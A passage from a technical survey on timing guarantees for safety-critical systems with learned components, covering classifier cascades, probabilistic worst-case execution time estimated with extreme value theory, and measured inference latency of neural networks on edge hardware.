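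The best fixed choice is A, C and E, which always finish within 48.0 milliseconds and raise false alarms in 4.6% of harmless cases. A, B and E would reduce that to 3.1%, but they can take up to 54.3 milliseconds. The system can still use them if it watches the clock:

1. It runs A, which typically takes about 18 milliseconds.
2. If A finishes within 20.8 milliseconds, there is enough time for B and E even at their slowest, so the system runs both.
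3. If A takes longer, the system runs D and E instead, which need at most 21.5 milliseconds.

A, D and E miss 7.0% of hazards, so the slower run also meets the limit on missed hazards. This unusually slow execution produces more false alarms, at 6.2%, but the system still meets its deadline.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 combinations of deadlines and limits with all seven classifiers. The average false-alarm rate was 6.2% for the best fixed choice, 5.2% for the plan that adjusts to elapsed time, and 4.8% for a hypothetical scheduler that knew every running time in advance. The fixed choice did better than the adjusting plan in 3% to 9% of the simulations, depending on which running time the planner treated as typical. Adding more classifiers did not always help. With all seven running and an alarm only when at least two agreed, the system missed 8.2% of hazards and had a false-alarm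 rate of 3.4%. The combination of A, B and E had slightly lower rates of both.

The limits in this study are weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. Each classifier's "longest duration" is the 99th percentile of its measured times, so about one run in a hundred took longer. The researchers suggest stopping a classifier that exceeds its limit and treating the result as a hazard. The miss rates also come from a small sample. A, B and E missed 48 of 600 hazards, which is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 10%, so the system might exceed the 8.5% limit in service.

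Even if the measured rates are exact, missing one hazard in twelve is far above 10⁻⁸. A table like this could support a rate that low only if the researchers had tested the classifiers on hundreds of millions of hazards.

### Cascades of classifiers that can decline to answer

Many inputs are easy, and a small network can classify them as well as a large one. An *IDK classifier* returns a class only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns "I don't know". In an *IDK cascade*, the system runs such classifiers one after another until one returns a class. The last classifier always returns a class. The aim is to minimise the expected time while always meeting the deadline.

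In *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines*, Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022) start with a guaranteed classifier that takes 10 time units and a faster one that takes 5 and answers 60% of inputs. Running the faster one first reduces the expected time to 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 but raises the longest time from 10 to 15, so this cascade is acceptable only if the deadline is at least 15.

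The best order for independent classifiers is from the lowest to the highest ratio of duration to probability of answering. Any classifier with a higher ratio than the guaranteed one is not worth running. For example, a classifier that has a duration of 3 and answers 20% of inputs has a ratio of 15, compared with 10 for the guaranteed classifier. Adding it between the two classifiers above would raise the expected time from 9 to 9.4.

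The deadline can rule out classifiers that would otherwise save time. Another example has three independent IDK classifiers: X takes 1 time unit and answers 40% of inputs, Y takes 3 and answers 90%, and Z takes 2 and answers 50%. The guaranteed classifier takes 10.

| Deadline | Best cascade before the guaranteed classifier | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 |
| 11 | X | 7 |
| 13 | Y | 4 |
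| 14 | X, Y | 3.4 |
| 16 | X, Y, Z | 3.22 |

Three extra time units reduce the expected time from 10 to 4, but another three save less than 1.

Real classifiers are rarely independent. In their study of arbitrary dependences, Abdelzaher and colleagues tested four versions of ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks, on 50,000 photographs. If the networks were independent, all four would have declined to answer for 5.4% of the pictures, but they did so for 31.8%. The researchers then added a hypothetical classifier that is guaranteed to answer and takes 1,000 milliseconds. An engineer who assumed independence would expect the cascade to take 111 milliseconds on average, but it takes 405.

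The order chosen under the mistaken assumption gives a cascade that is only 0.05 milliseconds slower on average than the best one. But an engineer who relied on the 111-millisecond figure to plan battery use, or to decide how much other work fits on the processor, would be wrong by a factor of almost four. The deadline is safe in either case, because the designer checks it by adding up the longest durations of all the classifiers in the cascade.

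Classifiers that used different sensors were less dependent on one another. In a second case study with sound, vibration and camera images, all four classifiers abstained together on 3.1% of inputs, compared with the 1.3% expected if they abstained independently.

### Classifying in two steps

Telling an SUV from a coupé is often easier than identifying the exact model, and a specialised network can then distinguish between the SUVs. *Timely Classification of Hierarchical Classes* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2025) extended cascades to such hierarchies of classes. The method combines classifiers for the broad group, specialised classifiers for each group, and *global* classifiers for identifying the model directly.

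One of their examples shows why an overall success rate is not enough to choose between these. Two thirds of the cars are SUVs and the rest are coupés. Finding the group takes 10 time units, after which the specialised classifier takes 20 for an SUV and 50 for a coupé, so the average is 40. Suppose the designer adds a global classifier at the start that answers half of all inputs. If all its answers are for SUVs, which would otherwise take 30 each, it saves an average of 15 per input. A global classifier that takes 18 would then make the system slower, although a designer who simply halved the overall average would expect it to save 20 and be worth adding.

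The researchers tested the method on two sets of recordings. In the first, the system identified four car models from sound and vibration. The best cascade began with a global classifier, although the fastest classifier was one for the broad group. The cascade's expected time was 11.2% lower than that of the best simple alternative, such as running the fastest classifiers first. In the second, the system recognised eight human activities from a motion sensor on the shin, and the saving was 7.4%. The method requires a lot of calculation in advance. Finding the best plan took 155 minutes with five classifiers of each kind, including five specialised ones per group.

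### What survives when the probabilities are wrong

The expected times depend on how often each classifier answers, and those rates may change in service. Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023), in *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, therefore let the designer choose a factor that limits the effect of wrong estimates. If the factor is 2, the cascade's expected time is at most twice that of the best cascade for the true probabilities, whatever they turn out to be.

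In their example, a quick classifier takes 5 units of time, a medium one takes 8 and the guaranteed one takes 20. According to the estimates, the quick classifier answers 30% of inputs, the medium one answers 70%, and 90% of inputs get an answer from at least one of the two.

| Order | Expected time if the estimates are right | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, quick, guaranteed | 11.5 | 2.6 |
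| Quick, medium, guaranteed | 12.6 | 1.65 |
| Quick, guaranteed | 19 | 3.125 |
| Guaranteed only | 20 | 4 |

If the medium classifier never answers and the quick one always does, the order in the top row takes 8 + 5 = 13. The best cascade would take 5, which gives the factor of 2.6. A designer who wants a factor of at most 2 has to start with the quick classifier, which increases the expected time by about 10% if the estimates are right. Using only the guaranteed classifier gives a worse factor of 4, because it always takes 20, even if the quick classifier could have answered every input in 5.

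With the ResNet classifiers, this protection added less than 2% to the expected time. The fastest cascade had an expected time of 141.87 milliseconds and a largest possible factor of 8.58. Requiring a factor of at most 5 raised the expected time to 144.05 milliseconds. These figures assume a deadline of 450 milliseconds and a guaranteed classifier that takes 250 milliseconds.

The deadline also holds whatever the probabilities are. Neither guarantee covers accuracy. Baruah and colleagues assume that the confidence thresholds are high enough to keep the share of wrong answers within the system's design limits. If that share rises once the system is in use, the cascade can still meet its deadline and expected time while giving many more wrong answers.

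### Whether a guaranteed classifier exists

The ResNet experiments and the robust cascades both used a hypothetical guaranteed classifier with a running time the researchers assigned. Baruah and colleagues suggest several real candidates in their 2022 work on deadlines. One is a human expert, such as a driver deciding whether a partly hidden sign shows a lower speed limit. The driver would have to answer before the car reaches the sign, and no one can prove an upper limit on how long a distracted driver takes. Another is a very large network, which always returns an answer, though the answer may be wrong.

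The last classifier could also return "unclassifiable". This avoids a guess, but the vehicle must still decide what to do next. A car on a motorway, unlike one waiting to pull out, cannot stay where it is.

In their study of dependence, Abdelzaher and colleagues accept that a guaranteed classifier may not be available and offer a weaker requirement instead, for example that the cascade must answer at least 92.5% of inputs. The four classifiers with different sensors could meet this requirement, since at least one of them answered 96.9% of the time, but the four ResNet networks together answered only 68.2%. In the work on hierarchies, the system registers a fault if the last classifier fails. The fault can start a recovery procedure, and the designer then has to include the time for that procedure in the deadline.

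### Whether a confident answer is correct

In this literature, a classifier "succeeds" when it returns a class, whether or not the class is right. Designers limit errors by setting the confidence threshold. In the ResNet study, the researchers set each network's threshold so that at least 95% of its answers on the test pictures were correct.

A cascade can be right less than 95% of the time even if each classifier, tested alone, gets 95% of its answers right, because later classifiers receive only the inputs that earlier ones declined. Suppose the first classifier answers 800 of 1,000 pictures and gets 760 right, which is 95%. The second, if run on all 1,000, would answer them all and get 790 of those 800 and 160 of the other 200 right, which is also 95%. But in the cascade it receives only the other 200, so the cascade gets 760 + 160 = 920 out of 1,000 right, or 92%. The designer has to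 test the whole cascade to find its true error rate.

Unfamiliar inputs are a more serious problem. A threshold chosen on clear days may not work in fog, because the network can be just as confident but wrong much more often. In their work on hierarchies, Abdelzaher and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the thresholds are valid only while inputs resemble the training data, and that confidence values may otherwise be incorrect. They do not measure how often this occurs. The hazard-perception study cites research from late 2022 in which trained classifiers performed much worse in some practical settings, while simpler traditional methods were less prone to this. That finding concerns performance and does not establish how confident the classifiers were when they failed.

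Overconfidence is particularly harmful in a cascade because the system stops at the first confident answer. The cascade with a fast classifier that takes 5 time units and a guaranteed one that takes 10 has an expected time of 9 when the fast classifier answers 60% of inputs. If fog makes the fast classifier overconfident and it answers 90%, the expected time falls to 6. An engineer who monitored only running times would see an improvement, even though the guaranteed classifier now checks only 10% of inputs instead of 40%.

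The vehicle with three detectors has a similar weakness, because it relies on each detector's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the fast detector returns 10⁻⁴ in fog but actually misses one hazard in ten, the vehicle then runs only the medium detector. Even if the medium detector still achieves its typical 10⁻⁵, the true probability of missing a hazard is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the target. The worst-case uncertainties are supposed to prevent this, but a designer would have to prove that they hold for every input the detector could receive.

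In the hazard-perception study, Abdelzaher and colleagues rely on measured miss rates rather than the classifiers' own confidence. The plan continues after one classifier reports "clear", so a later classifier can still detect a hazard that an earlier one missed. This gives some protection if fog affects only one classifier, but the measured rates also come from past conditions. The researchers suggest preparing separate tables and plans for different environments, though the system would then have to recognise which environment it is in.

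For cascades, the work on hierarchies proposes a detector that forces the classifiers to return "I don't know" on unfamiliar inputs. The guaranteed classifier would then run more often, but the designer has already allowed time for it. The detector can also fail. If it recognises 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the cascade still treats the other 5% as familiar.

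## Statistical estimates of rare execution times

The hazard-perception study used the 99th percentile of measured times as a limit. But a safety argument may need a duration that only one run in a million exceeds, and engineers often cannot measure enough runs to observe it. According to *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019), the usual margin of, say, 20% above the longest measured time comes from industrial practice and engineering judgement, and nothing guarantees that it is large enough.

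*Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis*, which Burns and Edgar introduced in 2000, instead estimates rare execution times from the pattern of the longest measured times. It relies on *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that hydrologists also use to estimate the height of rare floods.

### From measured runs to a rare duration

Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017), in *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time*, describe the method in six steps:

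1. Run the program many times on the real hardware and record how long each run takes.
2. Keep only the long times. Either divide the runs into equal blocks and keep the longest from each (*block maxima*), or keep every time above a threshold (*peaks over threshold*).
3. Test whether extreme value theory applies to these values.
4. Fit a curve to them. Block maxima call for a generalised extreme value distribution, and values above a threshold call for a generalised Pareto distribution.
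5. Compare the curve with the measured values.
6. Choose a small probability and read off the duration that a run exceeds with that probability.

Choosing the block size or threshold involves a compromise. With 10,000 runs, blocks of 100 leave 100 values, and a threshold at the 95th percentile leaves 500. A lower threshold would leave more values, but many would come from ordinary runs that provide little information about the rare ones.

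For values above a threshold u, the fitted curve is

P(X > x) = q × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

X is the execution time, q is the share of runs above the threshold u, and σ sets how widely those runs spread. The *shape parameter* ξ determines how quickly the probability falls as execution time grows. If ξ is negative, no run can take longer than u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes q × e^(−(x − u)/σ), so each additional σ of execution time divides the probability by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly and execution time has no upper limit.

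Suppose 5% of runs take more than 20 milliseconds and σ is 1 millisecond. The table gives the durations that one run in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion would exceed.

| Shape parameter | One in 1,000 | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 23.2 ms | 26.6 ms | 28.3 ms |
| 0 | 23.9 ms | 30.8 ms | 37.7 ms |
| 0.1 | 24.8 ms | 39.5 ms | 68.9 ms |

These curves can hardly be told apart with a sample of 1,000 runs, because they differ by less than 2 milliseconds at the edge of the sample's range. For one run in a billion, they differ by 40 milliseconds. Jiménez Gil and colleagues warn that estimates are very sensitive to small changes in method, and that two implementations of the same fitting procedure can give different results. Some early studies fitted a Gumbel distribution, which fixes the shape parameter at zero. Edgar later acknowledged that this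 may not suit every program.

A real example is a radar system that estimates people's posture, for instance to detect falls in a bathroom. In *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) ran it on a Raspberry Pi 5 with five settings, the more accurate of which take longer. They calculated a "worst-case" limit for each setting from hardware measurements, using the 99.9th percentile plus a 5% margin. To check these limits, they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the slowest 5% of 10,000 radar frames per setting.

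| Setting | Stated limit | Time that one frame in a million exceeds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Light | 13.8 ms | 14.2 ms | 14 ms |
| Light | 22.4 ms | 23.1 ms | 23 ms |
| Balanced | 33.6 ms | 34.4 ms | 35 ms |
| Precise | 44.2 ms | 45.3 ms | 45 ms |
| Ultra-Precise | 54.8 ms | 56.1 ms | 55 ms |

No frame missed its deadline in these tests, but the fitted curves put the one-in-a-million duration above the stated limit in every setting and above the deadline in four. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe their limit as a probabilistic bound and suggest a margin of about 8% for systems that need a stronger guarantee. The shape parameters were between −0.12 and −0.08, so each curve has a maximum duration, but that maximum applies only under the conditions measured.

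### Tests that resemble service

An extreme-value estimate can be right only for conditions like those in the sample. The conditions that trigger long error-handling paths are difficult to include. Jiménez Gil and colleagues give the example of a car's steering software after a tyre has burst, a situation that would be dangerous to reproduce on the road.

Suppose one run in 100,000 takes an error-handling path that adds 20 milliseconds. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing that path. The curve may then fit the measured times perfectly and still greatly underestimate the longest execution times. Testing every branch of the program is also not enough, since the running time depends on which branches occur together. For processors with randomised caches, researchers have developed methods that add an allowance for combinations of branches the tests did not cover.

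Execution time can depend more on the input data than on the path. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) studied software that locates a vehicle by aligning laser scans with a map. The software is part of Autoware, an open-source autonomous driving system, and has 100 milliseconds to process each scan. Takano built ten test inputs and ran each one 3,000 times. The production version's median time ranged from 32 milliseconds for the easiest input to 978 milliseconds for the hardest, but for any single input, the slowest run took at most 2% longer than the median. A tail fitted to repeated runs of one input would therefore describe small variations in the hardware and would not show how long a more difficult scan could take.

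Takano also replayed a recorded drive through Istanbul, and the overrun rate depended heavily on the test conditions. In one replay, the software received poor initial estimates of the vehicle's position and had only a small section of the map. It took more than 100 milliseconds to process 284 of the 501 scans that overlapped the map, an overrun rate of 57%. In another, it had a larger map, four processor threads and a system for recovering a lost position, and only 3 or 4 of about 34,000 scans per run overran, a rate of about 0.01%.

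To depend less on test inputs, Takano wrote a version of the program that limits the amount of work. It accepts at most 2,000 laser points, compares each with at most 64 nearby map cells, and repeats the process at most 31 times, for a maximum of 3,968,000 comparisons. One test input reaches this maximum. The limit holds for every input the program accepts, but an engineer still needs to know how long each step can take on the chosen processor.

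Other programs on the same chip can also invalidate an estimate. Zheng and colleagues ran the Precise setting on one core and programs that heavily used memory and cache on the other three. The longest execution time rose from 39.2 to 46.8 milliseconds, exceeding both the deadline and the one-in-a-million estimate. The researchers report that 2.1% of frames missed the deadline, but the true rate is uncertain because they also give a 99th percentile of 42.7 milliseconds, which would mean the rate was below 1%.

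An even larger discrepancy appeared without any competing programs. In separately scored frames, the Balanced setting never missed its 35-millisecond deadline, and the fitted curve implied that only one frame in a million would take longer than 34.4 milliseconds. In a continuous 30-minute recording, a version fixed to this setting missed the deadline in 2,416 of 27,000 frames, or 8.9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the misses to frames in which the number of people changed. This does not explain why the complete system had no misses in the same recording, since the system should choose the same setting for that deadline. If the 8.9% is correct, misses were almost 90,000 times as frequent as estimated, even though this recording differed from the separately scored frames mainly in being continuous.

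### Dependent runs and rejected fits

The standard formulas assume that runs are independent, so that one slow run does not make the next more likely to be slow. If slow runs come in groups, 1,000 measurements contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would, and the formulas understate the uncertainty of the estimate.

Takano checked whether run times were independent before using any estimate. For each of six inputs, he fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to each of three sessions of 1,000 runs. He then measured the *autocorrelation*, which is 0 if a run's time has no linear relationship with the times of later runs and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. Independent runs would have given values of about 0.03, but the highest was 0.74. One of the 18 fits also failed to match the long times in its own sample.

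Takano therefore rejected all the extrapolations and reported only the longest measured times. One estimate looked plausible because it was only 6.5% above the longest measurement, but in his words "plausible-looking fits do not override failed assumptions". Few engineers would have noticed the problem from the fitted curve alone. Earlier researchers had made the problem even harder to notice by using the chi-squared test, which mainly checks the middle of a distribution. Later studies used a test of the tail instead.

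Hardware designers have tried to make runs more independent by adding randomness, for instance with caches that choose at random which entry to replace. Jiménez Gil and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee independence, and report better results from randomising the measurements after collecting them. This can make a sample suitable for the standard formulas, but if slow runs come in groups on the road, they will still do so. Extreme value theory also has versions for dependent data, which estimate how strongly the extremes cluster.

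### How many runs are enough

*Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (Lyholm, Soret and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of sample size for a satellite that looks for ships in its own pictures. The satellite saves energy by running its graphics processor slowly, but it must deliver the result within 500 milliseconds with 95% probability, so it needs to estimate how long the ship detector takes at each clock speed.

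The researchers ran the detector on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers with graphics processors. They processed 56 images 1,000 times each at every available speed and fitted a gamma distribution to the execution times. Then they repeated the fit with much smaller samples, using 100 samples of each size. The small samples understated the tail of the distribution, so the satellite ran at too low a speed and missed its deadline in well over 5% of cases. With samples of about 1,000 runs or more, the miss rate settled close to 5%.

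This is encouraging for a 95% target, because 50 of 1,000 runs lie beyond it. An engineer would need 50 million runs to have 50 beyond a one-in-a-million duration. The study compared every choice with the gamma distribution fitted to the full data, so it measured the error from having too few runs but not from choosing the wrong kind of curve.

An engineer can avoid assuming a particular distribution by using an inequality that holds for all of them. Lyholm and colleagues tried one that needs only the average and the standard deviation. For 95% certainty, it requires allowing for execution times up to 4.4 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution. The satellite therefore had to run its processor faster. Using a gamma distribution instead cut energy use by more than half.

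Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, set out to make such inequalities less wasteful. They start from Markov's inequality:

P(X ≥ b) ≤ E(X^k) / b^k

E(X^k) is the average of the execution times after each is raised to the power k. Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds in 99% of runs and 50 milliseconds in the rest. With k = 1, the average is 10.4, so at most 10.4% of runs can take 100 milliseconds or longer. With k = 4, the limit falls to 0.07%.

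The inequality guarantees a bound only if the engineer knows the true average. A sample average doesn't account for long runs missing from the sample. If k were high enough, the formula would then give a probability close to zero of exceeding the longest measured time by any given amount. Toba and colleagues therefore restrict k. They also replace the power with functions that level off for large values, so that a single very long run affects the result less.

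Toba and colleagues tested the method on five functions from Autoware, which they ran in a driving simulator. From 10,000 runs of each function, they estimated the duration that one run in 100,000 exceeds, then compared it with a reference value from a million runs. The new estimates were 1.09 to 1.37 times the reference value, compared with 1.12 to 1.43 for the older method based on powers. The reference values are uncertain because only about ten of the million runs exceed each one. Toba and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs representative measurements, as extreme-value fits do.

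### Randomness and ignorance

Davis and colleagues use two imaginary programs, each with ten inputs that take values from 1 to 6, to show how an exceedance probability can express either randomness or ignorance.

In program A, half of the input combinations lead to a path that takes 40 processor cycles. The other half lead to ten instructions, each of which takes between 1 and 6 cycles at random, like a roll of ten dice. Program B looks up its running time in a table with an entry for each of the 60 million input combinations, so it contains no randomness, but nobody knows how the entries are arranged. The table contains a similar mix of times, so the two programs could look alike to someone who only measured them.

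Suppose an analyst finds for each program a duration with an exceedance probability of one in a million. For program A, this probability describes randomness in the hardware and applies separately to every run, so an occasional longer run is consistent with it. For program B, it expresses how confident the analyst is that no run can take longer, so a single longer run proves the limit wrong.

The difference matters for a controller that can tolerate one late result but not two in a row. In program A, the probability that two particular consecutive runs both exceed the limit is one in a trillion. In program B, it can be as high as one in a million, because the same inputs always take the same time. When a car is waiting in front of a complicated scene, its software may receive almost identical inputs many times a second, so if one run is too slow, the next ones probably will be too.

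### Errors in adding up probabilities

To calculate the probability of a missed deadline, an analyst has to add up the execution times of several runs. The calculation is much simpler if the analyst can treat the runs as independent, and probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET) curves are supposed to make this safe. Bozhko, Marković and colleagues show in *What Really is pWCET?* (2023) that the standard definition of pWCET does not guarantee that it is.

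Their example uses a program that cycles through four paths taking about 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds, each varying by up to 2 milliseconds. The starting path is unknown, so a correct curve for a single run assigns a probability of 25% to each of 12, 22, 32 and 42 milliseconds. The program starts every 50 milliseconds and has priority over a task that needs 110 milliseconds and must finish within 200.

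Before that deadline, the program runs four times and takes each path once. The four runs take at least 92 milliseconds, so the other task needs at least 202 milliseconds in total and always misses its deadline. A calculation that treats the runs as independent includes impossible cases, such as four short runs in a row, and gives the other task about a 25% chance of finishing on time. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, who devised the program, also warned against this calculation, but their definition alone does not rule it out.

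Bozhko and colleagues propose a stricter definition. If a curve satisfies it, an analyst can treat the runs as independent draws from that curve without underestimating the total time, even if the real runs depend on each other. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step. In the example, assuming 42 milliseconds for every run would be safe, but that is the ordinary worst case. A curve fitted to measurements does not automatically satisfy the definition, so the engineer still has to show that it does.

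Another error in the theory concerned when tasks start. In worst-case analysis, a task on a single processor typically waits longest when all more urgent tasks start at the same moment, known as the *critical instant*. Researchers assumed that this moment also gave the highest probability of a missed deadline. Chen, Günzel and colleagues (2022) refuted this assumption and revised the analysis in *Critical Instant for Probabilistic Timing Guarantees*.

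A small example shows how the assumption fails. An urgent task starts every 20 milliseconds and usually takes 4 milliseconds, but one run in ten, at random, takes 14 milliseconds. A less urgent task needs 8 milliseconds and has a deadline 12 milliseconds after it starts. If both start together, the less urgent task misses its deadline only when the urgent one takes 14 milliseconds, which has a probability of 10%.

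Now suppose the less urgent task starts 13 milliseconds after the urgent one. If that urgent run is long, it delays the less urgent task by 1 millisecond. The next urgent run then interrupts the task before it can finish, and the task ends up 1 millisecond late. The task is also late if the next urgent run is long. The probability of a miss is therefore 1 − 0.9² = 19%, almost twice the figure for the supposed worst case.

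*Accelerating Probabilistic Response-Time Analysis* (Takahashi, Yano and Azumi, 2025) uses the revised method, which assumes that the system stops any task that reaches its deadline. In a period of length t, the method counts ⌈(t + D)/T⌉ runs of each urgent task instead of ⌈t/T⌉, where D is that task's deadline and T the time between its starts, to allow for a run that began earlier and has not finished. In the example, with a deadline of 20 milliseconds for the urgent task, it counts two urgent runs instead of one. Together with the 8 milliseconds of other work, these take at least 16 milliseconds, so the method gives a limit of 100%, which is safe but useless in this case.

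Takahashi and colleagues point out that methods built on the old assumption need to be reassessed. An engineer who relies on an older estimate of the probability of missed deadlines should therefore check how the analysis chose the starting times. In *Formalize pRTA from "Critical Instant for Probabilistic Timing Guarantees"*, Bozhko (2024) began a computer-checked version of the revised analysis.

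### From risk per run to risk per hour

A small probability per run can still mean frequent exceedances. At 30 runs a second, one exceedance per million runs means one every 9.3 hours on average, or one every 33 seconds across 1,000 vehicles. Exceedances may cluster if the runs are not independent.

Engineers often express the target for catastrophic failures in aviation as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A program that runs 30 times a second runs 108,000 times an hour. If every exceedance caused such a failure, the probability of an exceedance per run would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴.

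Testing cannot demonstrate a rate this low. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n. Zheng and colleagues saw no missed deadlines in 10,000 frames per setting, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean one miss every 2.8 minutes on average.

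To support a limit of one in a million runs, an engineer needs 3 million runs without an exceedance, which take about 28 hours at 30 runs a second. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 vehicles driving day and night 342 years. Simulation is not necessarily faster. Toba and colleagues needed about two weeks to record a million runs, and at that pace 3 billion runs would take 115 years.

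Butler and Finelli gave the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether engineers could reach such low failure rates by combining several independently written programs. The calculated rate would hold only if the programs failed independently, and the tests needed to confirm this would again take far too long. Extreme-value analysis has a similar limitation. It can use a few thousand runs to estimate the execution time exceeded with probability 10⁻¹⁴, but only by assuming that the pattern in those runs continues far beyond anything the engineer has measured.

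### The case for probabilistic estimates

Supporters of probabilistic timing analysis accept many of these limitations, but compare the method with the alternatives. Adding a 20% margin to measured times also depends on representative tests, and it doesn't show how often runs will exceed the margin. Measuring on the real chip also avoids the detailed processor model that static analysis requires.

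Benedicte, Abella and colleagues argue that probabilistic measurement also makes it easier to quantify the effect of timing anomalies, such as a cache hit that slows down the rest of a program. This helps with anomalies that occur during testing, but measurements cannot account for an anomaly that only unusual inputs would trigger.

Randomised hardware can help with some of these rare cases. With an ordinary cache, a particular combination of inputs and memory contents might always cause a very long run, and a test could easily miss it. Davis and colleagues suggest that a cache with random replacement may smooth out such isolated cases. Long runs then depend more on chance and less on one undiscovered combination, so a sample is more likely to reveal their pattern. Davis and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is worthwhile if the system is still not fully understood.

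Jiménez Gil and colleagues also point out that an exceedance need not cause a failure. In a well-designed system, a task that exceeds its estimate may miss its deadline only if other tasks also run unusually long, and even then a fallback may prevent harm. An engineer could therefore accept a much higher probability of exceedance per run than 10⁻¹⁴. If one exceedance in 10,000 led to a dangerous failure, the limit needed to keep such failures below 10⁻⁹ per hour would rise to about 10⁻¹⁰ per run. However, this argument depends on the long runs and any failure of the fallback having separate causes. Heavy memory traffic, for example, could slow several tasks and the fallback at once.

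Researchers can also test the statistical method itself on programs whose true worst case is known. Jiménez Gil and colleagues describe such experiments, which show how often an estimate is too low and how incomplete tests affect it. For a new program, the engineer can compare the estimate with further measurements. At 30 runs a second, a little over a day of measurement is enough to check a one-in-a-million estimate under the same conditions. An estimate of one in 10¹⁰ cannot be checked this way, so the engineer would have to support it with knowledge of the program and the processor.

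## Experiments on the running time of learned components

Most scheduling methods for learned components assume that a network's longest running time is known. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, expect many networks with fixed layers to run in a predictable time. Recent measurements support this for a network running alone on a processor. In other conditions, the same network can take a hundred times longer than usual, often because of something outside the network.

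### When running time is nearly constant

In *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, Kang (2026) ran neural networks on NVIDIA Jetson Orin boards at fixed clock speeds and measured the running time of eight configurations 100,000 times each. In all eight, the 99.99th percentile was at most 10% above the median. Running times can also be regular in complete systems. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), an autonomous boat that collects floating waste took an average of 248 milliseconds to process a camera image, with a standard deviation of only 3.7 milliseconds.

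Even when most runs take similar times, a few may take much longer. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) compared the running times of the same network, with the same input, on a graphics processor and a main processor. Times are in milliseconds, and the 99th percentile is an average over test sessions.

| Processor | Competing load | Runs | Mean | 99th percentile | Longest |
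|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics | None | 500 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 3.92 |
| Graphics | Memory | 2,000 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 6.79 |
| Graphics | Storage | 300 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.88 |
| Main | None | 500 | 171 | 220 | 250 |
| Main | Memory | 500 | 178 | 209 | 265 |

Without competing load, the graphics processor's 99th-percentile running time was only 4% above the mean, but its longest run took more than three times the mean. The longest times are hard to compare between load conditions. Storage load raised the 99th percentile considerably, but the longest run under that load was shorter than the longest without load, probably because a few hundred runs contain very few extreme ones.

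Many published figures could not reveal rare, very slow runs. According to *Input Resolution Matters* (2026), researchers often report the speed of object detectors as a mean time or an average frame rate. *TurboVLA* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, gives the median of 50 runs. If one run in 1,000 takes far longer than the rest, 50 runs have about a 5% chance of including such a run, and even then the median would hardly change.

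### A 98-millisecond run of a 0.8-millisecond network

On most systems, the main processor has to start the network for every image and wait for it to finish. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) used five image classifiers on an RTX A6000 graphics card to test how much this matters. They reserved one core of the main processor for the program that starts the network, and loaded other cores with file and memory operations. They ran each classifier 50,000 times.

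The classifier EfficientNet-B0 had a median running time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its longest run took at least 98 milliseconds, over 100 times as long. For the other four, the longest and shortest runs differed by 1.05 to 2.15 milliseconds. If only one of the 50,000 runs stalled, the 99.99th percentile would not show it, because five runs lie above that percentile. An engineer who used that percentile as a time limit would have excluded the 98-millisecond run without knowing that it existed.

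Sinha and colleagues attribute the delay to a rare stall on the main processor's side. Reserving a core keeps other programs off it, but all programs still share the operating system, drivers and memory. To remove this influence, the researchers let the graphics processor check for new images and start the network itself. The longest and shortest runs then differed by at most 0.086 milliseconds. Both tests used the same networks and load, so the comparison is good evidence for their explanation.

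The same change cut the longest delay in a complete camera-to-display system from 18.8 to 13.4 milliseconds. The change requires fixed clock speeds, memory allocated in advance and a reserved part of the graphics processor. It does not prevent competition for cache and memory bandwidth, and delays still rose when five programs ran side by side instead of one.

More familiar remedies can make running times less predictable. *FALCON* (2026) describes a vision system whose network runs on a chip with configurable circuits. When other programs kept the main processor busy, the longest run rose from 1.05 to 1.78 times the median. Giving the vision program real-time priority raised the ratio further, to 3.56 and 4.09 in two variants. Reserving cores for the whole program lowered it to 1.08.

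### The effect of the memory clock

To save energy, some systems run the graphics processor at the lowest clock speed that should still meet the deadline. Choosing that speed requires a prediction of the network's running time. Kang found that such predictions are based on the clock speeds of the main and graphics processors but leave out the memory clock. On the Jetson boards, the memory runs at 3,199 megahertz in the 25-watt power mode and at 2,133 in the 15-watt mode. Kang derived a prediction at the faster memory speed, used it at the slower one, and compared the result with a prediction derived at the slower speed.

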